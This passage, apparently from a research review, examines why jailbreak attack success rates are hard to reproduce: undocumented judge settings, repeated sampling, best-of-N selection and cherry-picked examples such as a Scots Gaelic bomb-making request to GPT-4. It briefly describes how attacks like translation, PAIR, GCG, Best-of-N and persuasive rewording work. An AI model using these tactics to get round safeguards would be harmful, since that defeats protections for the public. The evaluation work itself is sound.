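Lost time matters less than it used to. The agents took 28 minutes on average to rebuild an attack, less than Chu and colleagues' testers needed to get a typical benchmark working. The more lasting problem is that, without the original code, nobody can check whether the rebuilt attack matches the one in the paper.

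### When the code is available and the result still falls short

The agent that repaired low-scoring attacks could work for longer than the agents that wrote the code, and it improved five of the six attacks it received. Fang and colleagues report that the average shortfall fell from 16.2 points to 7.6, though the final rates in their main results give an average of 5.7. They conclude that errors in the rebuilt code caused most of the shortfall, and that papers alone may be enough for a good reproduction.

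The first conclusion is reasonable, but the six attacks are poor evidence for the second, because four of them had official code. The agents had read that code and still produced versions that were too weak. Attacks with code needed repair nearly as often (four of 22) as attacks without it (two of eight). SCP, one of the two without code, was still 11.8 points too low after the repair.

ISA was the only attack that did not improve, and its rebuilt version already followed the official code. Fang and colleagues suspect the message formatting, the length limit, and the way the software assembles the prompts for ISA's two rewriting steps. The repair agent could edit only the attack and its test script, not the software around them.

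The gap could also be due to chance if both runs used only 50 requests. The official code was not enough to settle the question, but a log of the exact messages and settings the original team sent to the model would help, because another team could compare it with its own line by line.

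## How much can an undocumented judge change the result?

That log would also have to cover the judge. Two teams can send identical prompts and receive identical responses but report very different attack success rates (ASRs) because they scored the responses differently. If a paper names only the judge's model, a second team has to guess the other settings in the table.

| Setting | Two choices a team could make | What can change |
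|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Llama Guard 3 with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters | One version may accept responses that the other rejects |
| Instructions | Success means any answer, or only specific and usable help | Vague answers turn from successes into failures |
| Score threshold | At least 3 out of 5, or only 5 out of 5 | Partial help counts or doesn't |
| Temperature | 0 or 1 | At 1, borderline responses get different verdicts on different calls |
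| Number of calls | One verdict, or ten that must all agree | Borderline responses rarely pass ten times |
| Text to be judged | The whole response, or only the part the model wrote | The attacker's own words may count towards success |
| Choice among several responses | Any success counts, or another model picks one response first | More responses give the judge more chances to say yes, rightly or wrongly |
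| Unreadable verdicts | Leave them out, or count them as failures | The number of successes stays the same but the percentage changes |

### An attack that ranked first and last

Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three open-weight models (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B) with 50 requests from AdvBench, and scored the responses with three judges. The first, keyword matching, counts a response as a success if it contains none of the refusal phrases on a list. The second is a classifier from an earlier study, trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers. It gives each response a risk score and counts scores above 0.5 as successes. The third is a larger model, Qwen3-30B, which follows the StrongREJECT criteria. The table gives the average ASR over the three target models.

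| Attack | Keyword matching | Classifier | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Iterative rewriting | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| AutoDAN (a genetic search for prompts) | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| PAP (persuasive rewording) | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
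| ICA (harmful example answers in the prompt) | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |

The translation attack succeeded in 144 of 150 cases according to keyword matching, but in only 4 of 150 according to Qwen3-30B. Changing the judge from keyword matching to Qwen3-30B moved translation from first place to last and PAP from seventh to first. Nguyen and colleagues looked at 50 of Vicuna's final responses to the translation attack and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Keyword matching counts such responses as successes because they contain no refusal phrase, even though they don't help an attacker.

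Qwen3-30B was not always stricter than keyword matching. On Vicuna, it counted PAP as successful for all 50 requests, while keyword matching counted 46. Keyword matching misses a real success when a response opens with an apology but then helps anyway. Qwen3-30B may also have counted some failures as successes, but nobody labelled the responses independently to check.

### How the responses reached each judge

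Nguyen and colleagues admit gaps in their record of which responses each judge assessed. The translation attack produced four responses to each request, one each for Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani, and three other attacks also produced several responses per request. Keyword matching counted a success if any response passed. A separate scoring model picked one response for the classifier to assess. Qwen3-30B scored every response and kept the highest score.

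The columns therefore compare whole procedures, and a low figure for the classifier could be due to the model that picked the response. Nguyen and colleagues now say that all three procedures drew on the same set of responses, but the thesis behind the study doesn't fully specify which responses each judge received.

These gaps don't threaten the main finding about translation. If Qwen3-30B scored all four responses, it had as many chances to find a success as keyword matching did. If it was given only one, 2.7% may be too low, but the discarded responses would have to be full of useful answers to bring that figure near 96%. Chance also can't explain a difference of 140 cases out of 150.

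PAP's first place is less secure because Qwen3-30B also wrote PAP's persuasive prompts, and a judge may score responses to its own prompts higher. However, Qwen3-30B also guided PAIR's search, and PAIR still came sixth out of eight when Qwen3-30B did the final scoring.

Using the best of several responses also increases the effect of a judge's mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a judge wrongly accepts 1% of failed responses. If it scores 50 responses to each request and its mistakes are independent, it will report a success on 39.5% of requests even if every response failed. To correct for this, a reader needs to know both the judge's error rate on single responses and how many responses it scored for each request.

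### Where the score becomes a success

The rescaling step missing from the thesis's printed formula affects which responses pass. If the code had also skipped that step and averaged the raw ratings, every response that wasn't a refusal would have scored at least 1 and passed the threshold of 0.5. If the code had instead divided the average by 5, a response with two ratings of 3 would have scored 0.6 and passed. The correct formula gives that response 0.5, which fails.

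The published average scores suggest that the code did rescale correctly. The correct formula gives scores in steps of one eighth, so an average over 50 requests must be a multiple of 0.0025, and all 27 averages are. Dividing by 5 would give multiples of 0.002, but several of the averages, including 0.0150, are not.

However, one pair of figures doesn't fit the stated threshold. For translation on Vicuna, the ASR is 6%, or three successes in 50 requests, and the average score is 0.0350, for a total of 1.75. The lowest possible score above 0.5 is 0.625, so three successes should total at least 1.875. The figures would fit if the code also counted scores of exactly 0.5 as successes. The mismatch could also be due to a misprint, or to the average and the ASR being calculated from different responses.

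The threshold made little difference in this study because Qwen3-30B gave few middling scores. On all three models, PAP's average score equals its ASR, so every success got full marks and every failure got zero. Other judges spread their scores more widely, which makes the threshold matter more. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate responses from 1 to 5 and treated 3 or more as harmful, which includes partial help with many caveats. *ReSI* (2026), a paper on making models safer, also uses a five-point scale but counts only a 5 as harmful.

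The *ReSI* protocol is better documented than most examples in this section. It gives the judge's full instructions, its temperature (0), the maximum length of its output and the rule for long conversations, which is to keep the highest score. But it identifies the judge only as GPT-4o, a name that covers several snapshots.

### Twelve ways to ask the same question

Two teams can use the same judge model and definition of harm but word the judge's instructions differently. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 sets of instructions for one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. All 12 defined a harmful response as one with specific, actionable information that enables the harmful act. In some, the judge had to check each claim separately, and in others it had to give an overall assessment. Half also gave it the role of an expert.

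The judge applied all 12 instructions to the same set of responses, which six models gave to 400 HarmBench requests without any jailbreak. It called between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's responses harmful, depending on the instruction. Much of that range came from wording alone. Among the three instructions that combined an expert role with claim-by-claim checking, the rate was 13.3% when the judge was "an expert in AI safety assessment" and 33.3% when it was "a seasoned content safety specialist".

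Those 20 points come mostly from requests to reproduce copyrighted text, for which the harmful rate varied by 39.6 points across the 12 instructions. No other category varied by more than 5.4 points. When each category's range is weighted by its number of requests, copyright accounts for about four-fifths of the total. The definition of harm fits these requests badly because it is unclear what harmful act a few paragraphs of a novel would enable, so small changes in wording could more easily change the verdict.

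A test set without copyright requests would probably be much less sensitive to the judge's wording. AdvBench is mostly about crime, malware and abuse. But jailbreaks tend to produce more half-answers than plain requests do, and Zhang's experiment doesn't show how a judge would score those under each of the 12 instructions. It also can't show which wording is right, because Zhang had no human labels to compare the results with.

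The models' ranking varied less than the percentages. DeepSeek V3 was the least safe under every instruction, while GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had similar rates, often swapped places.

Zhang left out the 4.6% of verdicts that the software couldn't read because the judge had not followed the output format. Counting them as harmful could have more than doubled MiniMax M2's rate, which never exceeded 4.2%, though it would hardly matter for a model with a rate of 30%. Few readers would think to look for this rule, and those who did would need the scoring code to find it.

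### What the judge reads

In some attacks, the attacker writes part of the response. DIJA, for example, gives a partly finished answer to models that fill gaps in a text. A judge that reads the completed text then scores the attacker's words together with the model's.

*The Tokens Strike Back* (2026), which tests a defence against such attacks, scored the same completions twice, once as a whole and once with only the parts the model had filled in. Any difference between the two scores comes from the scoring, since the responses didn't change. Neither method is always right. The whole text can look harmful because of what the attacker supplied, but the model's part may mean little without the sentences around it. A paper therefore has to report which text its judge received.

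Translation raises a similar problem. In their experiment, Nguyen and colleagues used software to translate the responses back into English before scoring them. A poor translation could make a useful answer look like nonsense, so a team using different translation software might get a different ASR with the same judge.

### Ten verdicts in a row

A model that acts as a judge can also give different verdicts on the same response if its temperature is above 0. Monteuuis and colleagues studied this in *The Great Pretender* (May 2026), using two versions of Llama Guard 3 to judge four attacks (PAIR, TAP, Best-of-N and Crescendo) on five open-weight models. Best-of-N sends many randomly altered copies of a request, and Crescendo escalates over several turns of a conversation.

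In their example, a judge evaluates ten responses. Seven are clearly harmful, and the judge always labels them harmful. The other three are borderline, and it labels each one harmful half the time. The attack success rate (ASR) is 100% if it labels all three harmful and 70% if it labels none of them harmful.

With one judge call per response, a team has a one-in-eight chance of scoring 70% and the same chance of scoring 100%. Scores of 80% and 90% each have a three-in-eight chance. Two teams would differ by the full 30 points about 3% of the time, but they would get the same score only 31% of the time.

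Now suppose a response counts only if the judge calls it harmful *k* times in a row. If p_i is the probability of a harmful verdict for response i on one call, and the calls are independent, the expected ASR is

$$\mathrm{ASR}(k)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i^{\,k}$$

Applied to the ten responses, different rules give very different results.

| Rule | Expected ASR | How much it varies |
|---|---|---|
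| One call | 85% | From 70% to 100% |
| Ten calls, all harmful | 70% | Almost always exactly 70% |
| Ten calls, at least one harmful | 100% | Almost always exactly 100% |

Both rules for combining ten judge calls give highly repeatable results, but those results differ by 30 points. A paper that reports only that the judge assessed each response ten times omits the most important detail, which is how the ten assessments were combined.

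Monteuuis and colleagues used the strict rule, which requires all ten verdicts to be "harmful". Compared with a single verdict, this rule lowered the ASR by 12 to 24 points in the 11 combinations of attack, model and judge they tested. In one combination, PAIR's ASR fell from 96% to 80%.

They conclude that single verdicts inflate the ASR, but a single verdict and ten harmful verdicts in a row measure different things. In the example, the expected single-call result of 85% is an accurate average of the probabilities. The strict rule also removes many responses that the judge usually calls harmful. A response with a 90% chance of a harmful verdict on each call has only a 35% chance of getting ten in a row. The rule is useful for finding responses that the judge consistently calls harmful, but an ASR measured this way is not a corrected version of an ordinary one.

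### Which way does temperature move the result?

When Monteuuis and colleagues set the judge's temperature to 0, asking for one verdict or ten made no difference. At a temperature of 1, the ten-verdict ASR was between 15 and 54 percentage points lower than at 0. Crescendo's ASR fell the most, from 86% to 32%.

Their summary instead says that raising the judge's temperature from 0 to 1 inflates the single-call ASR by up to 54 points. The detailed results support a fall, not a rise, and a simple calculation shows that the summary can't be right for a judge that chooses between two verdicts.

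At temperature 0, such a judge always gives the more probable verdict, so a response it doesn't judge harmful must have less than a 50% chance of a harmful verdict at temperature 1. Moving from temperature 0 to 1 would therefore raise the expected single-call ASR by less than 50 points, even if every response were just below that 50% threshold. For the same reason, it couldn't lower the ASR by more than 50 points. If a response must be judged harmful in all ten calls, the ASR can fall by more than 50 points, because responses that are always judged harmful at temperature 0 may almost never get ten harmful verdicts at temperature 1.

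An unreported high temperature could raise or lower a paper's single-call ASR, depending on whether more of the borderline responses were just below the threshold or just above it. A reader who relied on the summary to compare a published ASR with their own would wrongly assume that the paper had overstated its result.

The sizes of the effects are also uncertain, because the experiments probably used only ten prompts, with five runs each. A difference of 54 points is still too large to be due to chance. But the gap between a 12-point and a 24-point fall could easily be due to chance, so the figures don't show which attacks or judges are more affected. The fact that the ASR fell in all 11 combinations doesn't mean much either. A response that passes ten checks has also passed the first, so the strict rule can never produce a higher ASR on the same verdicts.

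It is also not entirely clear whether the ten checks all judged the same response. Monteuuis and colleagues describe ten verdicts on one fixed response in some places, but mention generating the response again in others. The results at temperature 0 suggest that the response stayed the same, because new responses would sometimes have been refusals and the ASR would have dropped with more checks.

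The judge can also affect the attack before the final scoring, because many attacks use one to decide when they have found a working prompt. When Monteuuis and colleagues required ten harmful verdicts during the search instead of one, the final ten-verdict ASR rose by 12 to 30 points. The judge's temperature during the search changed the result by up to 30 points for Best-of-N with the larger version of Llama Guard, and by at most 8 points for the other attacks. A paper may therefore need to report two sets of judge settings, one for the search and one for the final score.

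A judge's verdicts, like a target model's responses, can vary between runs even at temperature 0. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 judges on which of two responses was safer, and repeated the test at temperature 0. GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its verdicts and GPT-4o changed 3.1%, while one Mistral model changed none. The overall results moved by less than 1 percentage point because changes in opposite directions mostly cancelled out.

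### A closed judge ages like a closed target

The provider of a closed judge can change or withdraw it, just as with a closed target. If the provider changes the model but keeps its name, the scoring code will still run, but the verdicts will come from a different judge. The matched runs of TAP and DeepInception in *Jailbreak Foundry* used "GPT-4" as the judge, with no snapshot date given, so readers can't tell whether the same version scored the original experiments.

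Results on an open-weight target can also depend on a judge that is no longer available. A team may have kept an exact copy of Llama 2 and every prompt, but it can't repeat the scoring if the original judge was a closed model that its provider has since retired.

Schwinn and colleagues left closed models out of their study partly because providers update or withdraw them without notice, and partly because sending harmful material for judging often got accounts suspended. A suspension halfway through would leave some responses without a verdict, and those responses probably wouldn't be a random selection.

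Researchers can avoid most of this with an open-weight judge. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) reports that HarmBench's classifier, rerun on 596 responses, reproduced 98.7% of the benchmark's stored verdicts, even though the new copy was compressed to 4 bits. The classifier may still misjudge some responses, but a second team that uses it can expect nearly the same verdicts.

### Scoring the old responses again

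If the original team saved its responses, a second team can rescore them to find out how much of a gap comes from the judge. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) used this method in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, rescoring their own stored responses with GPT-5-mini instead of their original judge, GPT-5-nano, without querying the target models again. Across 60 combinations of model, attack and defence, the ASR fell by 6.8 points on average, with changes between −22 and +1.

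For one attack on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the attack success rate fell from 59% to 39% when GPT-5-mini judged the same saved responses. Without those responses, a team that repeated the experiment with GPT-5-mini as the judge might have concluded that Google had made the model safer.

Write A(J, R) for the ASR that judge J gives to a set of responses R, with 1 for the original experiment and 2 for the new one. The gap between the two published figures then has two parts:

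$$A(J_2,R_2)-A(J_1,R_1)=\underbrace{A(J_2,R_1)-A(J_1,R_1)}_{\text{change of judge}}+\underbrace{A(J_2,R_2)-A(J_2,R_1)}_{\text{change in responses}}$$

Suppose the second team sends the prompts to Gemini again, scores the new responses with GPT-5-mini and gets 36%, which is 23 points below the original 59%. Scoring the old responses with the new judge gives 39%, so 20 points come from the judge and 3 from the responses. Those 3 could be due to a change in Gemini or to random variation. This comparison doesn't require access to the original judge, because the paper already reports its result on the old responses.

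The split can depend on which responses the team scores twice. In the data from Zhang, Guan and colleagues, the new judge lowered the ASR by 12.3 points on average when the model had no defence, but by 2 points or less with a defence that had already brought the ASR close to zero. If the new target refuses almost everything, swapping judges will change the ASR little on the new responses but a lot on the old ones. A team that still has access to both judges can score both sets of responses and report all four figures.

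A judge that hasn't changed can still give different verdicts on the same responses. In two experiments, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave the same 100 responses twice, and the judge changed seven verdicts in one experiment and three in the other. The attack success rate moved by only 1 point each time. If a team gives old responses to a judge of the same name and five verdicts in 100 differ, the most likely explanation is the judge's normal inconsistency. If 20 differ, nearly all in the same direction, the provider has probably changed something.

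The choice of judge can matter far more than that. Zhang, Guan and colleagues also gave stored responses to four judges, and for one attack on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one judge put the ASR at 83% and another at 31%. They had picked out this attack, which disguises requests as computer code to complete, because the judges disagreed on it most. The judges seem to have differed over whether a half-finished program counted as a success.

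Changing the judge doesn't always have a large effect. *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a test of how well models recognise physical dangers, rescored the same responses from five models with two other judges in place of GPT-5. No score changed by more than 1.5 points. The judges had reference answers and specific criteria for each part of the response, which probably left less to their discretion. The test did not involve jailbreaks, which often have no reference answer.

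Teams that compare results with and without an attack can at least use the same judge for both. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium that runs standard tests, applies one evaluator and one set of grade boundaries to each model before and during an attack. This prevents a change of judge from looking like an effect of the attack. The judge may still make more mistakes in one condition than in the other, because an attack can change the style of the responses. In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, the keyword matcher found a success rate of 0% when Llama 2 received the plain requests and 92% when it received them in translation.

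## When do published examples and rates show only the successes?

Using the same judge throughout a paper doesn't help readers who see only the responses that passed. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) reported in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* that translation alone was enough to jailbreak GPT-4. They translated 520 AdvBench requests into 12 languages with Google Translate, sent them to gpt-4-0613 at temperature 0, and translated the responses back into English. Scots Gaelic had an ASR of 43% (224 of 520 requests), compared with 1% for the original English. As an example, the paper printed the start of GPT-4's answer to a request for bomb-making instructions. In it, GPT-4 agreed to help and began a first step before the text ended in an ellipsis.

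Souly and colleagues sent the same Gaelic sentence to the same snapshot, also at temperature 0. The responses still varied, so they printed three in full. All three began much like the original, but none gave any useful information about explosives. Bowen, Emmons and colleagues (2024) later wrote in *How to evaluate jailbreak methods*, an article for general readers, that the first few sentences had looked like a successful replication. After reading the rest, they called the attack "at best only partially successful".

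### Why the two studies disagree

| | Yong and colleagues | Souly and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | gpt-4-0613 | gpt-4-0613, with similar results on gpt-4-0314 |
| Requests | 520 from AdvBench | One of the 520 shown in detail, with no count of any others |
| Bomb-making response | Opening only | Three responses in full |
| What counts as success | Encouraging the harm, or suggesting at least one step that brings the user closer to it | Specific and convincing information that answers the request |

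GPT-4 answered the Gaelic request in both studies, so the two teams disagree only about whether the answer was useful. They probably disagree mainly because their standards differ. A vague list of steps could pass under the 2023 guidelines and still be worthless by the standard of Souly and colleagues, so both teams could be right about the same response.

Souly and colleagues also wrongly list the 2023 paper among those that count any response without an explicit refusal as a success. Its human labellers marked nonsense, misunderstandings and answers with nothing to act on as "unclear", and these did not count towards the attack success rate (ASR). The table shows this for the four low-resource languages (those with little text available for training).

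| Language | Success | Refusal | Unclear | ASR if every non-refusal had counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% | 82.9% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% | 54.8% |
| Hmong | 28.8% | 4.6% | 66.5% | 95.4% |
| Guarani | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% | 81.7% |

Several other explanations are possible. The unprinted part of the original response may have been more useful than the three new responses. If 30% of GPT-4's responses to this request were useful, three useless ones in a row would occur about a third of the time. OpenAI could have changed something around the snapshot between the two tests, though a new filter would more likely have caused a refusal than a vague answer.

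Machine translation may also have made the answers look worse than they were. A Gaelic speaker could check this by reading the untranslated responses. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) reports that human translators raised success rates by 28.6% for isiXhosa and 30.6% for isiZulu in tests of newer models.

Finally, the bomb-making response may not be typical of the other 223 successes. Yong and colleagues say many of the harmful responses were coherent and on topic, although less detailed than those from AIM. But the other success they printed doesn't support this claim well, because GPT-4 gave ordinary advice, suggesting a VPN when asked for a tool to get around government censorship.

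The re-run is good evidence that the printed example was misleading, and a reason to doubt that 43% of the requests got useful help. A better estimate would require rescoring the responses to all 520 requests.

Later tests can't settle the question either, because they used different models or accessed the model differently. In the 2026 study, translation alone no longer worked well on models such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. In January 2024, a BGR reporter tried a slightly reworded Gaelic request in ChatGPT and got a refusal (*ChatGPT 'hack' that used uncommon languages to get banned info*, 2024). GPT-4 had also refused 45% of the Gaelic requests in the original study, so one refusal is weak evidence for the headline's claim that the problem "seems to be fixed".

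### Other places to pick the best result

A paper can also select successes when it calculates or presents a percentage. Yong and colleagues report in their abstract that GPT-4 gave actionable help 79% of the time. That figure counts a request as a success if any of the four low-resource languages worked, so it allows up to four attempts. The average for a single language was 35%. The paper explains this rule and gives the rate for each language, so a careful reader can see the difference.

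The four attempts also affect the paper's claim that translation matches or surpasses other jailbreaks. With one attempt per request, AIM succeeded on 56% of the same requests, and translation into Zulu, the best single language, succeeded on 53%. Translation's 23-point lead over AIM therefore came from the extra attempts.

Researchers who run a search several times can report only the result from the best seed. If an attack's ASR has a standard deviation of 5 points across seeds, the best of five runs will be about 6 points above the average, and the best of ten about 8 points above it. A second team that runs the search once should expect a lower figure, even if it does everything correctly.

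The choice of target model can make a larger difference. In experiments by Nguyen and colleagues with Qwen3-30B as the judge, the persuasive-rewording attack PAP had an ASR of 100% on Vicuna, 36% on Qwen3-8B and 22% on Llama 2. An abstract that reported only the Vicuna result would be accurate, but readers could easily mistake 100% for the attack's general success rate.

Attacks also have settings of their own, such as the prompt template or the number of examples in the prompt. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) argue in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* that papers should report results across all the configurations they tested. For PAIR and an attack based on an invented code, they found that other configurations succeeded on requests where the best one failed. An attacker who tried them all could therefore achieve a higher ASR than the best configuration alone, even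 though that configuration's ASR is already higher than a typical one's. A developer who blocks only the published configuration may leave the model open to the others.

No one seems to have counted how many jailbreak papers report only their best seed, configuration or target. Readers can usually detect this selection only if the paper reports how many were tried.

### Running the successful prompts again

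Selection also affects teams that obtain a paper's prompts. Suppose researchers have 100 attack prompts, of which 50 succeed 90% of the time and 50 succeed 20% of the time. One run gives about 45 successes from the first group and 10 from the second, for an ASR of 55%. They publish these 55 as the prompts that worked.

A second team sends the 55 published prompts to the same model. About 40.5 of the 45 reliable prompts and 2 of the 10 unreliable ones succeed again, or 77% of the 55. Nearly a quarter of the published successes now fail, although neither the model nor the prompts have changed. If the team also had the 45 prompts that failed the first time, about 12 or 13 of those would succeed, and the total would again be about 55.

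This is an example of regression to the mean. The first run picked out prompts that were both good and lucky, and the luck doesn't carry over to the second run. The effect grows with the attempt budget. If prompt i succeeds with probability p_i on each independent try, and researchers keep every prompt that succeeds at least once in K tries, the expected success rate on one further try is approximately

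$$r_K=\frac{\sum_i p_i\,[1-(1-p_i)^K]}{\sum_i [1-(1-p_i)^K]}$$

With K = 1, this gives the 77% above. With K = 10, nearly all the unreliable prompts succeed at least once, so the ASR rises to 95% while the success rate on a further try falls to 57%. A larger attempt budget therefore makes the attack look stronger and its published prompts harder to reproduce.

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), which introduced the Best-of-N attack, measured how often successful prompts worked again when each was resent 100 times. At temperature 1, text prompts produced a harmful response only 30% of the time on average. Image prompts succeeded 25% of the time and audio prompts 15%.

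For text, the rate ranged from 14.9% on Gemini Pro to 46.0% on Claude Sonnet. Temperature 0 raised these rates only to 15.0% and 51.7%, but it made individual prompts more consistent, so that each tended to either succeed or fail nearly every time. The paper's averages for the two temperatures are less reliable, because a caption gives 32% and 47% while the rates printed for the six models average 29% and 33%.

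If a second team had tried the successful Gemini Pro prompts and got a 15% success rate, its result would have matched the original team's repeat test. Without that test, the second team might have concluded that Google had fixed the model or that the paper was wrong.

*JailWAM* (2026), a study of models that control robots, also retested prompts that had already succeeded. For each of several prompt-writing models, the researchers sampled 1,000 prompts that had worked with at least one seed. The seed sets the starting arrangement of a simulated scene. As the researchers tested more seeds, up to 20, the share of prompts that remained successful fell for every prompt-writing model. Some decline was inevitable if a prompt had to succeed with every seed.

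### One response compared with 392

Selection can also distort comparisons between attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many papers compare ASRs that measure different things. They say a fair comparison requires underlying probabilities that are worth comparing and ASRs that measure them accurately. A drug trial would fail the first requirement if it compared two-year survival in one group with three-year survival in the other, however many patients it had.

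Their main example is a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues, who compared GCG with their own attack, Generation Exploitation, which leaves the request unchanged and varies the decoding settings. On Llama 2 13B Chat, the reported ASR was 89% for Generation Exploitation and 31% for GCG.

Generation Exploitation sampled eight responses with each of 49 combinations of settings, for a total of 392 responses per request, and a scoring model picked the best one for the judge. GCG improved its suffix over 500 steps, but the judge then scored only one response. Generation Exploitation's 89% is therefore close to the chance that at least one of 392 responses succeeds, while GCG's 31% is the chance that one particular response does. If each response had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 would be 98%.

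Chouldechova and colleagues then tested whether the decoding settings themselves made Llama 2 easier to attack. They took 100 requests from the original study and sampled 49 responses for each under every combination of settings. The ASR for a single response stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the ASR for the best of 49 rose with temperature.

Both results are possible because a higher temperature spreads the chance of success over more requests. For example, two requests might have success probabilities of 0% and 40% at a low temperature, and 15% and 25% at a high one. The average is 20% at both temperatures. With 49 tries per request at the low temperature, the first request never succeeds and the second almost certainly succeeds at least once, so the ASR is 50%. At the high temperature, both almost certainly succeed at least once, so the ASR is close to 100%.

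The comparison doesn't show that GCG is the better attack. For a more equal test, Chouldechova and colleagues suggest scoring 392 of the 500 suffixes that GCG tries during its search. But that search takes computing time that Generation Exploitation doesn't need, so Generation Exploitation might still do better if both attacks had the same computing budget.

Chouldechova and colleagues also doubt that elaborate jailbreaks always do better than persistence. Chu and colleagues had compared 17 jailbreak methods, making about 50 attempts with each but only one with the baseline, the unaltered request. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the baseline succeeded 31% of the time, the best jailbreak 88%, and most of the others less than 60%. When Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each unaltered request at a temperature of 2, the attack success rate was 83%.

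The 83% comes from a different judge, so it can't be compared directly with the 88%. It also overstates how much harmful help the model gave, because many of the 160 requests were fairly harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues consider only one of the ten requests about political activities a clear violation of OpenAI's policy. But the jailbreaks were tested on the same easy requests, so their high scores are also partly due to the test set.

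Giving two experiments the same budget and the same judge is still not enough to meet the second condition. If α is the true probability of success, TPR the share of real successes that the judge accepts, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly accepts, the expected ASR for single responses is

$$\mathbb{E}(\mathrm{ASR})=\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

Suppose two models are equally vulnerable, with α = 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. If it accepts 76% of the successes and 16% of the failures on the first model, the ASR is 46%. If it accepts 90% and 30% on the second, the ASR is 60%. The second model looks 14 points more vulnerable only because the judge makes different mistakes on its responses.

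### How a changed budget reversed a ranking

Nguyen and colleagues show how much the number of tries can matter when the target model, requests and judge stay the same. They compared DeepInception with iterative rewriting, in which the target model rephrases a request over several rounds. They ran both attacks on Vicuna with 50 requests, varied the number of tries each attack had, and used Qwen3-30B as the judge.

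| Attack | Original set-up | ASR | Revised set-up | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative rewriting | Five searches of up to five rounds | 64% | One search of up to five rounds | 16% |
| DeepInception | One response | 32% | Five responses | 66% |

Rewriting led by 32 points in the original comparison and trailed by 50 in the revised one. Both gaps are too large to come from the choice of 50 requests alone, which would explain about 19 points in the first and 17 in the second. But each set-up ran only once, and Nguyen and colleagues don't claim that a second run would produce the same gaps.

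The number of attempts may explain most of the fall in rewriting's success rate. If each search independently had a 16% chance of succeeding on every request, at least one of five would succeed 58% of the time, close to the observed 64%. The same calculation for DeepInception gives a rise from 32% to 85%, but the actual rate was 66%. Some requests are probably much harder than others, so extra attempts on them rarely help.

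The revised comparison may still be unfair. Both attacks are now limited to five judged responses, but the rewriting attack makes further calls to the model to rephrase the request and check for refusals. The ranking could change again if the budget were measured in computing time or money. A claim that one of these two attacks is stronger is unclear without a stated budget.

### Asking the same question 100 times

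In another experiment, Nguyen and colleagues used no jailbreak. They sent each of the 50 requests, unaltered, to Llama 2-7B-Chat 100 times at a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, the program they used to run the model. When the model answered each request only once, all three judges had found no successes. With 100 responses to choose from, keyword matching gave an ASR of 100%, the classifier 80% and Qwen3-30B 50%. One author, reading the responses informally, put the figure at about 42%.

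A jailbreak can have a success rate of zero with one try per request and 50% with 100 tries, even if each try has only a small chance of success. If each try succeeded 0.7% of the time, a test with one try per request would find no successes about 70% of the time, while 100 tries per request would succeed on about half the requests.

With so many responses per request, some of the successes could also be the judge's mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues found incoherent responses among those that scored well. The informal reading suggests that many of the successes counted by Qwen3-30B were real, but it relied on one person's judgement without written criteria. The reading is therefore better evidence that repeated requests sometimes work than that they work on 42% of the test set.

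Nguyen and colleagues hypothesize that safety training may make harmful answers rare without removing the model's ability to give them. The experiment is consistent with this idea, but the model is small and old.

The result also sets a high baseline for the eight attacks in the main experiment. DeepInception was the best of them on Llama 2, with a success rate of 30% as judged by Qwen3-30B, while asking the plain question 100 times reached 50%. The attacks had far fewer tries, so they may well be more efficient, but an attack that needs 100 attempts to reach 50% on this model would do no better than repeating the plain question.

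### What one success can prove

A researcher could reply that percentages don't matter, because a single success proves that the model is vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this use of testing, which they call an existence proof. They don't apply their criticism to work that looks for examples of bad behaviour without measuring how common it is.

One example of a model giving harmful help is enough to support the limited claim that it can do so under those conditions, and to disprove a developer's claim that it always refuses such requests. Even a rare success can matter, since an attacker may be able to try hundreds of times. A developer therefore doesn't need a reliable attack success rate before starting to fix the problem.

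The example has to be a real success, however. The opening of the Scots Gaelic response proves only that GPT-4 didn't refuse. Someone has to check the complete response against the original request to determine whether it gave dangerous help. The record also has to identify the model and settings, or nobody will know which system had the vulnerability.

A single success can't support an 80% success rate, a claim that one attack is better than another, or a claim that other models have the same weakness. It is also weak evidence of how useful the attack would be to a particular person. Researchers often use a judge to pick the one good response out of hundreds. An attacker who asks for code can run it to check whether it works, but a novice who asks for specialist instructions may not be able to tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one.

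A few failures are also weak evidence. If a prompt fails in all of n independent tries, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is roughly 3/n. Ten failures are consistent with a success rate of up to about 26% (3/n is slightly too high for so few tries), and 100 failures are consistent with a rate of up to 3%. A team that tries a published prompt once and gets a refusal has therefore not shown that the original success was false or that the provider has fixed the model.

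## Should working jailbreak prompts and responses be published?

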